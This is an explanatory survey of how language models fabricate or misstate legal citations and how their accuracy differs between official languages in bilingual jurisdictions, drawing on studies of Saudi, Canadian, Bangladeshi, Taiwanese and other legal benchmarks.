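# Language gaps in AI legal citation errors and legal search in bilingual jurisdictions

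## How language can affect an AI system's legal answers

A bilingual jurisdiction is a country, province or territory that makes, publishes or applies its law in two languages. New Brunswick, in Canada, enacts its statutes in English and French. Hong Kong uses English and Chinese, and Wales uses English and Welsh. People in these places can now ask legal questions of language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. That existing text contains far more English than French, and far more French than Welsh. A model may therefore give worse legal answers in one official language than in the other, even where both have equal status in law.

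Suppose a landlord in Moncton, New Brunswick, announces a rent increase halfway through a lease, and the tenant asks a chatbot in French whether this is allowed. The province's tenancy statute exists in English and French, and both versions are law, but a decision that interprets the statute may exist only in English. A good answer would name the right section, state its requirements correctly and perhaps cite a decision that applies it.

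### Fabrication, misstatement and abstention

An authority is a statute, regulation or court decision cited to support a legal statement. A fabrication is a citation to an authority that does not exist, or to a provision that does not govern the matter. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a study of invented citations in American court filings, reports that a plaintiff without a lawyer in a federal case in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. The tenant in Moncton would encounter the second kind of fabrication if the chatbot cited a real section on security deposits as the rule on rent increases.

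A misstatement is an error about the content, scope or current force of a real and relevant authority. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found one in the AI research tool of Westlaw, a legal database. The tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan, but the US Supreme Court held the opposite in that case. Errors like this are harder to catch than invented cases because the cited judgment exists, and someone has to read it to find the mistake.

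An abstention is a response that the model cannot answer or that no such authority exists. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It should have abstained, but it offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations", but not all of them define the term the same way. Magesh and colleagues count every false statement and every citation that fails to support its claim. Liu and colleagues count only citations that match no real case or that pair a real reference with the wrong case name, so their rates are much lower. Studies also score abstentions differently. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) counted an abstention as a non-error, while Magesh and colleagues put refusals in a separate class of incomplete answers. If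 abstentions count as non-errors, a model that declined half of its French questions could look more reliable in French than in English while helping French speakers less.

Models abstain far less often than they should. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, showed models passages from American court opinions and asked which of several holdings, or legal rulings, a cited case stood for. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 items, making "none of these" the correct choice. Six general-purpose models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. When the right holding was present, they abstained on fewer than 8% of items. This was a multiple-choice test with the models' reasoning set low, so the percentages do not transfer to ordinary chat. Still, the more frequent error is also the more harmful one, because a wrong citation can reach a court filing, whereas a needless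 abstention only leads to one extra lookup. The right authority will presumably be missing more often in a language with less legal text.

### Four places where language enters

The query language is the language the user asks in. A model may understand French less well than English, or miss that an ordinary French word has a narrower meaning in New Brunswick law. It may also infer the country from the language. A French question that does not name the province could get an answer based on law from France, which has produced far more legal text in French than New Brunswick has.

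The source language is the language the legal authority is written in, which may differ from the language of the query. For example, an English-speaking lawyer in Toronto may need a Quebec judgment written in French. The tool then has to find the French text from an English query and restate it in English without changing the rule.

Training data matters separately from either of these. New Brunswick has fewer than a million people and produces little case law compared with California or France, so an AI system may answer even English questions about its tenancy law poorly. A jurisdiction effect is a difference in error rate that comes from the legal system, regardless of the query language. Comparing English questions about American law with French questions about Quebec law would not separate this effect from the effect of language.

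Finally, a tool that searches a collection can find only what is in it. A publisher might hold all of a court's English decisions but only some of its French ones. The share of relevant authorities that a collection contains is its coverage, and even a model with perfect French cannot make up for gaps in coverage.

### Closed-book answers and retrieval

A closed-book answer comes only from what the model learned in training, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. The model answers questions the same way, adding one likely token at a time without consulting any legal source. This works well for a famous case such as *Brown v. Board of Education*, whose date appears in many texts. For an obscure case, the model may give an equally plausible but wrong year.

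Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search before the model writes:

1. A search component turns the user's question into keywords, or into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
2. It compares the question with the documents in the collection and ranks them.
3. The system copies the top few passages into the model's prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages, usually with citations.

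The model now answers using retrieved documents, but they may be the wrong ones. Search tools mostly look for similar text, while legal relevance also depends on the court, the date and the jurisdiction. A passage can closely match the tenant's question but come from another province or a repealed statute.

For a RAG tool the possible failures form a chain:

*chance of a sound answer = coverage × chance of retrieval if covered × chance of a faithful statement if retrieved*

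The collection must hold the right authority, the search must find it, and the model must state it correctly. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Query and source language | Coverage | Retrieval if covered | Faithful statement if retrieved | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

None of the French figures looks disastrous alone, yet the French speaker gets a sound answer half the time, compared with four times in five for the English speaker. By the same arithmetic, raising French coverage to the English level would lift the French result to 0.68, while raising French faithfulness to the English level would lift it only to 0.53, which suggests that improving coverage should come first.

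The formula leaves out cases in which the search fails but the model supplies the right law from memory. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. The half of the French answers counted as failures could be abstentions, which are fairly safe, or fabrications.

English-language tests have found problems at every stage. On coverage, Magesh and colleagues examined Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by its publisher's lawyers, not cases or statutes. It gave incomplete answers to 62% of queries, compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI. On retrieval, they judged that poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's erroneous answers. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a test on Australian law, shows that weak search can also cause errors in the written answer. Replacing one embedding model with a worse one raised the hallucination rate by 4.5 percentage points on average.

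The last step can fail even when the model has the right document. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of New York appellate decisions and asked whether the decisions supported each of 3,396 short claims. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy, but models still marked some unsupported claims as supported and were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. The study tested checking claims, which may be easier or harder than writing them, and all the material was in English.

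### The English-language baseline

Few combinations of law and language have more text available for training AI models than American law in English, so the error rates there show roughly how well these systems do under favorable conditions.

Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how often AI models answer legal questions wrongly, though it is now dated. They tested four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) with closed-book questions. The questions covered 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts, and ranged from naming the court that decided a case to stating its holding. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

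Those models are obsolete, but the pattern of their errors is still instructive. All four did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts, where most federal cases begin. Part of the difference comes from the questions. The citation reveals the level of the court, so a model asked to name the court has one candidate for a Supreme Court case and 94 for a district court case. That can't explain differences among the Supreme Court's own cases, which Dahl and colleagues ranked by prominence, using each case's position in the network of citations between cases. Errors fell as prominence rose, and for three of the four models they dropped sharply above the 90th percentile.

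The likely reason is that later judgments, textbooks and news reports restate a famous case many times, while an obscure ruling may appear in the training text once or not at all. Few later courts cite a French-language tenancy decision from New Brunswick, few commentators discuss it, and those who do may write in French, which has less training text. The prominence effect should therefore cause extra errors on minority-language law even in a model that reads French perfectly. A model should also make fewer errors on a leading judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, which appears in both languages, than on an obscure English-language trial ruling.

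This remains an extrapolation. Dahl and colleagues did not test a second language, and prominence did not explain everything in their data. Among the federal appeals courts, the models did worst on the highly influential one in Washington, D.C. Newer results on Thai law fit the prediction, though both the language and the legal system differ from those in the American tests. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Only five open-weight models, the kind anyone can download, recalled any Thai law without a search tool. With a search tool, 27 of the 33 models scored higher and six scored lower. The best model then scored 7.78 out of 10 on the rubric that Thai bar examiners use, and the best open-weight model scored 6.39. For the tenant in Moncton, a lot may therefore depend on which model the chatbot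 uses and whether it can search.

Search lowered the error rate on American law, but not to near zero. Magesh and colleagues ran 202 queries in the spring of 2024 and graded the answers by hand. The commercial tools, made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters (which owns Westlaw), gave false or wrongly supported statements on 17% to 33% of queries, and Westlaw's tool had the highest rate. GPT-4 without search did worse than all of them. The researchers chose hard queries, so the figures do not describe everyday use, and the products were changing during the study.

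Newer ChatGPT models fabricate fewer case citations than the earliest ones, but the decline has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of the models, released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These rates understate citation errors because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that a model had misdescribed. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones. That alone does not explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the least famous cases of all and had the lowest rate. The data cover only one company's models and stop a year ago, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

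Counting fabrications also depends on a database, so a language gap in the database could distort the count. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) checked the same model outputs against two snapshots of one national court registry, built ten weeks apart. With the fuller snapshot, the measured fabrication rate fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed. Liu and colleagues found that AI citation checkers can also mistake missing citations for fabricated ones. Of 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, a free American database, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as fabrications and GPT-5 flagged 25%. If a country's free database holds fewer French judgments than English ones, a count that treats every missing judgment as fabricated will find more fabrications in French, whether or not the model invents more.

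In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analyzed answers from eight RAG systems to 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg civil law. The best system made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its English answers and 8% of its French ones. Six of the eight systems did better on the French set by this measure. But all eight did worse on the French set when Das and colleagues counted only contradicted claims.

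Neither result isolates the effect of language. The two sets concern different laws, and the best system's French answers averaged 7.5 claims against 17.9 in English, so they had fewer chances to contain an error. To measure how asking in French affects accuracy, a researcher has to ask the same question about the same law in both languages.

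## The same legal question asked in two languages

Two studies from the summer of 2026 asked AI models the same legal questions in two languages and reached different conclusions. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three models about European and Saudi data protection law in English and Arabic, and concluded that fabrication depends on which law the question is about, not on its language. Knowles, Azadi and colleagues, in the National Research Council Canada paper *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML*, asked three much smaller models about Canadian rules in English and French, and found that the French answers were worse.

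Alrajeh's questions about each law are in both languages, so they can show the effect of query language (same law, different language) as well as the effect of jurisdiction. The Canadian design allows only the comparison between languages.

### Saudi and European data protection law

The European law is the GDPR, which has 99 articles, and the Saudi law is the Personal Data Protection Law, which has 43. Both cover consent, data breaches, transfers abroad and penalties, so similar questions can be asked about each. Alrajeh wrote 60 questions per law in parallel Arabic and English versions and took the correct answers from the official texts.

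Of the 60 questions, 24 asked directly which article governs a matter, such as the transfer of data to another country. Another 18 asked whether a given article governs a given subject, and for nine of them the correct answer was no. One of those nine asked whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs the reporting of data breaches, but that article is about portability, the right to take one's data to another service.

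The remaining 18 were trap questions that no article answers. Some asked where the Saudi law grants rights that exist only in the GDPR, such as portability. Others asked which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach, but that deadline appears only in the regulations made under the law. Alrajeh also asked about Article 32, which an amendment had repealed.

The three models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Alrajeh chose models that anyone could use for free in July 2026, reasoning that individuals and small organizations in the region mostly rely on free tools. The models answered closed-book, and the prompt allowed them to reply "no such article" or "unsure" instead of guessing.

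| Model | Answers scored | Direct questions right, GDPR | Direct questions right, Saudi law | Fabrication, GDPR | Fabrication, Saudi law | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 2% | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 8% | 38% | 55% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 42% | 76% | 65% |

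The fabrication and accuracy columns cover all question types. On the direct questions alone, the models named a wrong article in 60% to 77% of their answers about the Saudi law and in at most 6% of those about the GDPR. The differences between English and Arabic are much smaller. Nemotron and Gemini did better in English, while GPT-OSS did better in Arabic. On the trap questions, the models fabricated an article in 30% of English answers and 31% of Arabic ones.

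Of the 90 false citations that Alrajeh counted, 82 concerned the Saudi law. A reader would have trouble spotting the false citations. When a Saudi question had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one. The models also repeated certain errors, wrongly citing Article 13, on the duty to inform people, 12 times and Article 7, on consent, 10 times. They did not simply reuse article numbers from the GDPR. Alrajeh looked at 15 answers to trap questions about rights that have a well-known GDPR article, and none gave the GDPR's number.

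The models correctly replied that no article existed 89% of the time on traps about the GDPR, but only 50% of the time on traps about the Saudi law. They did worst on deadlines that exist only in the regulations, where six of nine answers cited an article of the law itself for the deadline. Two of the four answers about the repealed Article 32 attributed content to it. Nine and four answers are too few for reliable rates, but the errors matter because, as Alrajeh notes, adding a search tool would not fix them unless the collection records which texts are in force and which rank above others.

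When a question contained a false pairing, the models accepted it in 19% of 52 answers and rejected it in 64%. They confirmed true pairings only 58% of the time, so they weren't just agreeing with whatever the user proposed. Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates on false-premise questions in systems with a search tool.

The models' self-reported confidence barely differed between fabricated citations and correct answers, averaging 0.91 and 0.95 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1. A filter that blocked answers with confidence below 0.8 would still let through 91% of the fabrications. Alrajeh recommends that software look up every cited article in the official text before showing it to the user, and has compiled a bilingual index of the Saudi law's articles that could support this check.

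### Places that share a language

The two laws differ in age, reach and language as well as jurisdiction. The European Union adopted the GDPR in 2016, companies all over the world have to follow it, and one of its official texts is in English. Saudi Arabia issued its law in 2021, amended it in 2023 and publishes the authoritative text in Arabic. The models may perform poorly on the Saudi law because it is recent, because few people write about it, or because much of what they write is in Arabic. The last of these would be an effect of the source language, and it could lower accuracy whichever language the user asked in.

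Comparing places that all write their law in English removes source language as a factor. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) did this for Los Angeles, London and Sydney in *Place Matters*. They took 100 problems from a Reddit legal advice forum, covering housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic. They removed details that gave away the location, then told each model that the events had happened in one of the three cities. The model had to answer the question, cite a law down to the exact provision and summarize that provision. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and graded 900 answers from three late-2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

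The lawyers found errors in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. These figures include minor slips, such as a correct rule cited one subsection off. Major errors appeared in 24%, 37% and 46% of the answers, respectively. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist. In the other faulty answers, the law was real but the provision did not exist or the summary was wrong.

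Language can't explain these differences, and the amount of text about each place may not fully explain them. California gathers much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, compared with 78 for London. A model that has learned four or five of those codes may be able to handle most everyday problems there. The forum's users are also mostly American, so the problems may have suited American law better even after editing.

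A comparison within Sydney avoids some of these difficulties. The models made an error in 39% of answers when they cited the Fair Work Act 2009, a national employment law, and in all 32 answers when they cited the Residential Tenancies Act 2010, which applies only in the state of New South Wales. The gap is about 60 points, although the two statutes are in the same language and nearly the same age. The subject may explain part of the gap, because the models also did worst on housing when Curran and colleagues averaged the three cities. But the error rate on housing questions was still higher in Sydney (79%) than in Los Angeles (55%).

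Every summary that late-2024 models wrote of the New South Wales tenancy statute contained at least one error, even though the state has about 8 million people, roughly ten times as many as New Brunswick. The tenant in Moncton should therefore expect errors in either language.

So a gap as wide as the one between the GDPR and the Saudi law can arise even when the source language is the same. Source language may still have affected the Saudi results. Testing this would require adding a famous Arabic statute, or a recent and little-discussed English one, to Alrajeh's benchmark, which has neither.

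Curran and colleagues also found that a model's consistency predicted errors better than its self-reported confidence. They ran every prompt ten times and graded the most frequent answer. The more often a model had repeated that answer word for word, the less likely the answer was to contain an error (rank correlation −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). A legal information service could run this check, though users can't easily ask a question ten times themselves.

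### What the Saudi test could have missed

Alrajeh's conclusion about language is based on much less data than planned. Three models, 120 questions and two languages should have produced 720 answers, but daily limits on free use stopped collection at 372. Nemotron and GPT-OSS each gave about 80 answers per language, while Gemini gave fewer than 30.

With 80 answers per language and an accuracy near 60%, chance alone can easily move the difference between the two scores by 15 points in either direction. Nemotron scored 5 points higher in English, but the true difference could be anywhere from 10 points in favor of Arabic to 20 points in favor of English. A comparison of this size would usually detect a real gap only if it were about 20 points or more.

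Pooling the models gives a tighter estimate. If each model's answers split evenly between the languages, the average accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is about 62% in both English and Arabic, with a margin of error of at least 10 points on the difference. A large, general disadvantage in Arabic therefore looks unlikely, but there could still be a moderate one, for two reasons.

First, many of the questions were too easy or too hard to reveal a gap. The models got nearly all the direct GDPR questions right, and Nemotron and GPT-OSS got nearly all the direct Saudi questions wrong, which left little room for scores to differ between languages. Language should matter most for rules that a model has only partly learned. Alrajeh's language scores also combine the two laws, so a gap of 15 points on the Saudi law and none on the GDPR would appear as a gap of only 7 or 8 points.

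The missing answers also left many of the pairs incomplete. Alrajeh ran the questions in random order, so chance determined which answers went missing, and some questions have an answer in only one language. At these collection rates, one would expect about 56 of Nemotron's 120 questions to have answers in both languages, and about 6 of Gemini's. The comparison is therefore partly between different questions, which adds noise that a complete set of answers would have avoided.

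The comparison between the laws holds despite these limitations. Each model's overall accuracy was 47 to 60 points higher on the GDPR than on the Saudi law, far more than chance could produce in samples of this size. For these models, the choice of law seems to have mattered much more than the choice of language. The data are not sufficient to determine whether language had a small effect.

### Canadian rules in English and French

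Knowles and colleagues wrote 104 questions in English, and a native French speaker on the team translated them. The largest group, 54 questions, concerns Ontario's vaccination schedule. The rest come in tens:

- winter tires in Quebec
- driver licensing in British Columbia
- public health insurance in Alberta
- the rules of the road in New Brunswick
- hunting and sport fishing in Nunavut

Most of the questions ask for specifics. One asks when children in Ontario should receive the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough, tetanus, polio and Hib, and the correct answer is 2, 4, 6 and 18 months.

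A vaccination schedule is public health guidance, not a statute, and none of the questions asks for a citation. The study therefore measures something close to misstatement. It provides no direct evidence on fabricated citations, although annotators noticed that some answers referred readers to websites that do not exist.

The models were Phi-4-mini from Microsoft, Granite 3.2 from IBM and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. They have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is a rough measure of size. Their developers list French among the supported languages. Each model answered every question once in each language without a search tool, for a total of 312 answers in English and 312 in French across the three models.

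Annotators fluent in the language then compared every answer with the official one. They counted an answer as complete if it contained every part of the official answer, and as wrong if it contained at least one error. More than half of an answer's annotators had to agree on each label.

| Result | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, no errors | 62 (19.9%) | 39 (12.5%) |
| Incomplete and wrong | 137 (43.9%) | 175 (56.1%) |
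| Everything else | 113 (36.2%) | 98 (31.4%) |

"Everything else" covers complete answers with an error and incomplete answers without one, including refusals. About one in five English answers was complete and error-free, compared with one in eight French answers. Both rates are poor, and models this small are too unreliable for such questions. The direction of the language gap was consistent, though. Knowles and colleagues divided the questions into seven groups, and French answers were more often both incomplete and wrong in all seven. English had more complete, error-free answers in four groups, and the languages tied in the other three.

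The grading was less reliable in French. Knowles and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For labels marking a correct part of an answer, the average kappa was 0.81 in English and 0.77 in French. For judgments of whether an answer contained an error, the average was 0.80 in English but 0.65 in French, and one pair of French annotators reached only 0.52.

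The annotators also differed by language. Three graded the English answers and five graded the French, with one person in both groups. If the French annotators were stricter, part of the gap comes from their grading. Knowles and colleagues got similar results when they combined the labels in other ways, but that would not correct for a group that was stricter as a whole. Having bilingual annotators grade both versions of each answer would have been a better safeguard.

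The sample also contains fewer independent answers than its size suggests. Each question appears three times, once per model, and many of the vaccination questions are the same question in a second wording ("At what age" and "When"). The gap in complete, error-free answers is 7 points, with a margin of error of 6 points if all the answers are treated as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

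The language of the official sources may also have played a small part. Official information on most of the topics is available online in English and French, but British Columbia publishes its licensing pages in English, Simplified Chinese and Punjabi, but not French. Only 10 of the 104 questions concern that program, so the lack of French pages can't explain much of the gap. The way the models handle French probably explains more, since machine-translating the French questions into English, and the answers back into French, narrowed the gap.

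### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. The Canadian gap was 7 points on one measure and 12 on the other, and Alrajeh's comparison for a single model would usually fail to detect a gap of that size, so the same modest effect could explain both results. The studies also differ in ways that could make the effect itself larger in Canada.

**Model size.** Two of Alrajeh's models have about 120 billion parameters, at least 15 times as many as any of the Canadian ones, and small models seem to have more trouble outside English. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six models, none with more than about 5 billion parameters, on 199 multiple-choice questions from the Bangladesh bar exam, both in the original Bangla and in a machine translation into English. All six did worse in Bangla. Without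 any legal text to consult, the best model got 28% of the questions right in English and 10% in Bangla. A question counted as right only if the model picked the correct option in all four orderings of the choices.

No lawyer reviewed the English translations, but translation mistakes would more likely lower the English scores than raise them. A bigger complication is that the exam covers statutes from 1860 to 1908, which the colonial authorities enacted in English, so an English question is closer to the original wording of the rule. The experiment can't show whether the models were weak in Bangla generally or were better at recalling a law in the language of its original text.

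In a separate test, Mahadi and colleagues put the governing section of the law in the prompt, along with four irrelevant sections. Five of the six models gained 13 to 21 points in Bangla and 12 to 21 points in English. The test used different questions in each language, so the absolute scores are not comparable, but the models evidently could use a Bangla statute when the prompt included it.

Research outside law gives mixed evidence on whether model size explains language gaps. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, used automatic classifiers to find hallucinations in answers in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Rates were higher in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic, and the smallest model had by far the worst results. But *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), which compared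 medical answers in English and French from five models, found the widest gap in the 405-billion-parameter Llama-405B. OpenAI's o3 showed no gap, but its scores clustered near 18 points, so the test may have been too easy to reveal one. A large model can still have a language gap, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Alrajeh's models only had to return an article number, which is much the same in Arabic and English, while the Canadian models had to write their answers in French. *PolyFact* (2026), a study of how models recall facts in different languages, cites earlier research suggesting that a model may contain a fact and still fail to produce it in one language, either because it does not connect the question to what it has learned or because it fails to turn that knowledge into the right words. Asking for a number largely removes the second problem. Some of the Canadian models' French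 responses showed signs of that problem by using the English names of vaccines.

An article number is scored as right or wrong, but a Canadian answer counted as complete only if it contained every part of the official answer. This rule can widen a small gap between languages. Suppose a model gets each fact right 80% of the time in English and 75% in French. If the facts are independent, it will get all four parts of a four-part answer right 41% of the time in English and 32% in French, so a 5-point gap per fact becomes a 9-point gap per answer.

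The Bangladesh results show a similar effect in real data. In tests where the models could search the statutes, English was ahead by 7 to 19 points when Mahadi and colleagues scored a single ordering of the options, and by 12 to 30 points when they required the right answer in all four orderings. The gap widened for every model, so gaps from studies with different scoring can't be compared directly. The single-ordering figure matters more to a user who reads a single answer, while the strict figure better reflects whether the model knows the rule.

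Many of the Canadian questions ask for a number that varies by jurisdiction, such as an age or a date, and models can easily give the wrong jurisdiction's number. Ontario recommends the hepatitis B vaccine in grade 7, but some models said it was recommended from birth, which was the American guidance at the time of the study.

Rules of this sort also stood out in *TW-LegalBench*, by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026). They translated 2,727 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's 2024 professional exams into English and Simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was similar in all the languages. This is better evidence against a general language effect than Alrajeh's because it uses many more questions, though it concerns a single model from 2024.

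Differences between areas of law partly cancelled out in the average. GPT-4o did better in English on the Fair Trade Act and on the statute that requires public servants to declare their property, which draws on American ethics law. It did worse in English where the answer depended on a threshold specific to Taiwan, as in tax, border control and disability rights. Chen and colleagues suggest that English helps where a Taiwanese term has an exact English counterpart. In Simplified Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the translations, tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones. This improved results on the estate and gift tax but worsened them on land and business tax rules whose terms have no simple equivalent.

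The results for Taiwan and for Ontario's vaccination schedule suggest that a model may recall a local number best in the language that people mostly use to write about it. The Quebec questions in the Canadian study do not fit this pattern. Quebec is mainly French-speaking, so people presumably discuss its winter tire rules more in French than in English, but the French answers were more often incomplete and wrong. With only 30 answers per language on that topic, the exception may be due to chance.

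Of the four differences, scoring has the firmest support, because the gap in the Bangladesh data changes with the scoring method even when the models and questions stay the same. The others are plausible but untested, though they would not be hard to test. Researchers could give Alrajeh's questions to the Canadian models, or ask Alrajeh's models for the content of an article instead of its number.

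### Frontier models and case law

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested that year's frontier models (the most capable available) on the same legal questions in two languages and reported the scores for each language. Alrajeh used three free models and switched off Gemini's step-by-step reasoning so that all of them would run under similar conditions. Chen and colleagues gave the original Chinese questions to newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but compared languages only for GPT-4o.

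The closest thing to a test of frontier models is a remark in the Canadian paper, where Knowles and colleagues mention further experiments with large commercial models on an improved set of questions. They write that the answers were much better overall, but the gap between English and French seemed to persist. They don't name the models or give figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. Better evidence may come from CAN-Bench, a set of English and French questions that Bernier-Colborne, Gauthier and Vajjala are generating from public government documents (*Towards Custom AI Benchmarking for the Government of Canada*, 2026).

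Better models may make the gap harder to detect without removing it. If a model makes errors in 4% of its English answers and 6% of its French ones, French speakers encounter errors 50% more often, but a test with 104 questions would probably not detect the difference.

The paired experiments also leave out case law. Alrajeh's questions concern the articles of two statutes, the Canadian ones concern official rules and guidance, and the exams in Bangladesh and Taiwan were multiple choice. Models tend to be less reliable on court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked the authorities mentioned in models' exam answers and marked 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws. Those marked as hallucinated included real authorities whose content the model had misquoted. The exam was only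 in Japanese, so it can't show whether models would have invented fewer precedents in English. The effect of asking in French therefore remains unmeasured for the tenant in Moncton, who might want a decision on rent increases as well as the section of the statute.

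## What multilingual legal benchmarks show, and how they can mislead

The studies by Alrajeh and by Knowles and colleagues each compared two languages using little more than a hundred questions. Legal benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have thousands of items, and some cover more than 20 languages. But few of them ask a model to cite anything. A difference between two languages' scores also doesn't necessarily show that the model handles law worse in one of them, because it can come from the documents or the scoring program instead.

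### What the scores measure

Most legal benchmarks consist of classification, exam questions or other tasks based on a supplied text. In classification, the model reads a document and picks a label from a list, such as the type of court that issued it. Exam questions test legal knowledge and reasoning in multiple-choice or essay form. In the other tasks, the model summarizes the text, extracts information from it or predicts the outcome of the case.

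None of these scores measures how often a model makes up citations. A model can't invent a case when it only has to choose between "civil" and "criminal", and it doesn't need to remember one when it is given the judgment. In *One Law, Many Languages* (Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues, 2023), a small model scored over 95 out of 100 at finding citations in Swiss judgments, but it only had to mark citations that were already there, so even this high score doesn't show whether a model would invent them.

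Some benchmarks do penalize invented authorities. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used language models to grade essay answers and instructed them to deduct points for fabricated or incorrect citations of statutes. But the deduction goes into a single grade, so an answer that cites an invented statutory article can get the same score as one with weak reasoning.

Scores also depend heavily on test format. Fan and colleagues gave seven models the same 385 multiple-choice questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 answer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 69% with four options to 36% with 32. Its knowledge of the law was the same in both runs, so users can't infer from either figure how often it will be wrong.

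### Comparing fifteen languages

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) compares more languages on legal tasks than any other study. It uses five legal datasets and two general ones, with 15 languages in all, though no dataset covers every language. It tests Gemini 1.5 Flash, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two small Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Most results are based on 200 to 500 items per language.

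| Task (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning topics to EU laws (0 to 1) | 0.21 (English, French, Swedish) | 0.18 (Bulgarian) |
| Writing key phrases for EU judgments (1 to 5) | 3.79 (Maltese) | 3.32 (Greek) |
| Judging whether contract clauses are fair | 66% (English) | 61% (Italian) |
| Swiss law exams, multiple choice | 48% (English) | 40% (German) |
| General test of sentence logic | 73% (English, Spanish) | 56% (Thai) |

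Ioannou and colleagues conclude that legal tasks are harder than general ones. They report accuracy often below 50% on the Swiss exams and above 70% on the general test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The contrast is less clear than these figures suggest, because the general test has three options and the exam questions have four, so guessing gives higher accuracy on the general test. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash also answered 74% of the English exam questions correctly.

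On the legal tasks, most gaps between languages were small, and the wording of the instructions could matter more than the language. With a basic instruction to classify the contract clauses, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right about 52% of the time in Polish and 44% in English. After the instruction was rewritten twice to make the model judge more firmly, it reached 65% in Polish and 66% in English. Testing only the first version would have shown an 8-point advantage for Polish.

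Ioannou and colleagues also found that Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to do better in languages whose syntax, the way they build sentences, is more like that of English. To combine tasks with different scales, they converted each score like this:

*rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)*

The best language on each task gets a score of 1 and the worst gets 0, however close they are. On the contract clauses, Italian gets 0 with 61% accuracy, while Polish gets 0.8 with 65%. On the Swiss exams, German is the only language besides English, so it gets 0. Ioannou and colleagues point out these distortions and treat the result as a trend, not a precise measurement.

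Maltese does not fit the trend, because its combined score is high even though its syntax is the least similar to English of all the languages tested. It appears only in the two tasks on EU documents, where it scored 0.01 below English on one and 0.02 above on the other, so rescaling may have inflated its combined score. Syntax also may not be the cause of the trend, since languages that resemble English, such as French and Spanish, tend to have a lot of text available for training.

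French appears to be at a small disadvantage at most. It matched English on EU topics and trailed it by 0.27 points on key phrases and by 4 percentage points on the general test. With 200 items per language, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned the key-phrase scores, and if it grades less accurately in French or Greek, its mistakes will look like those of the model under test. Fan and colleagues checked for this problem in their own benchmark and found that model graders tracked human experts about equally well in English and German.

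### Different exams in German and English

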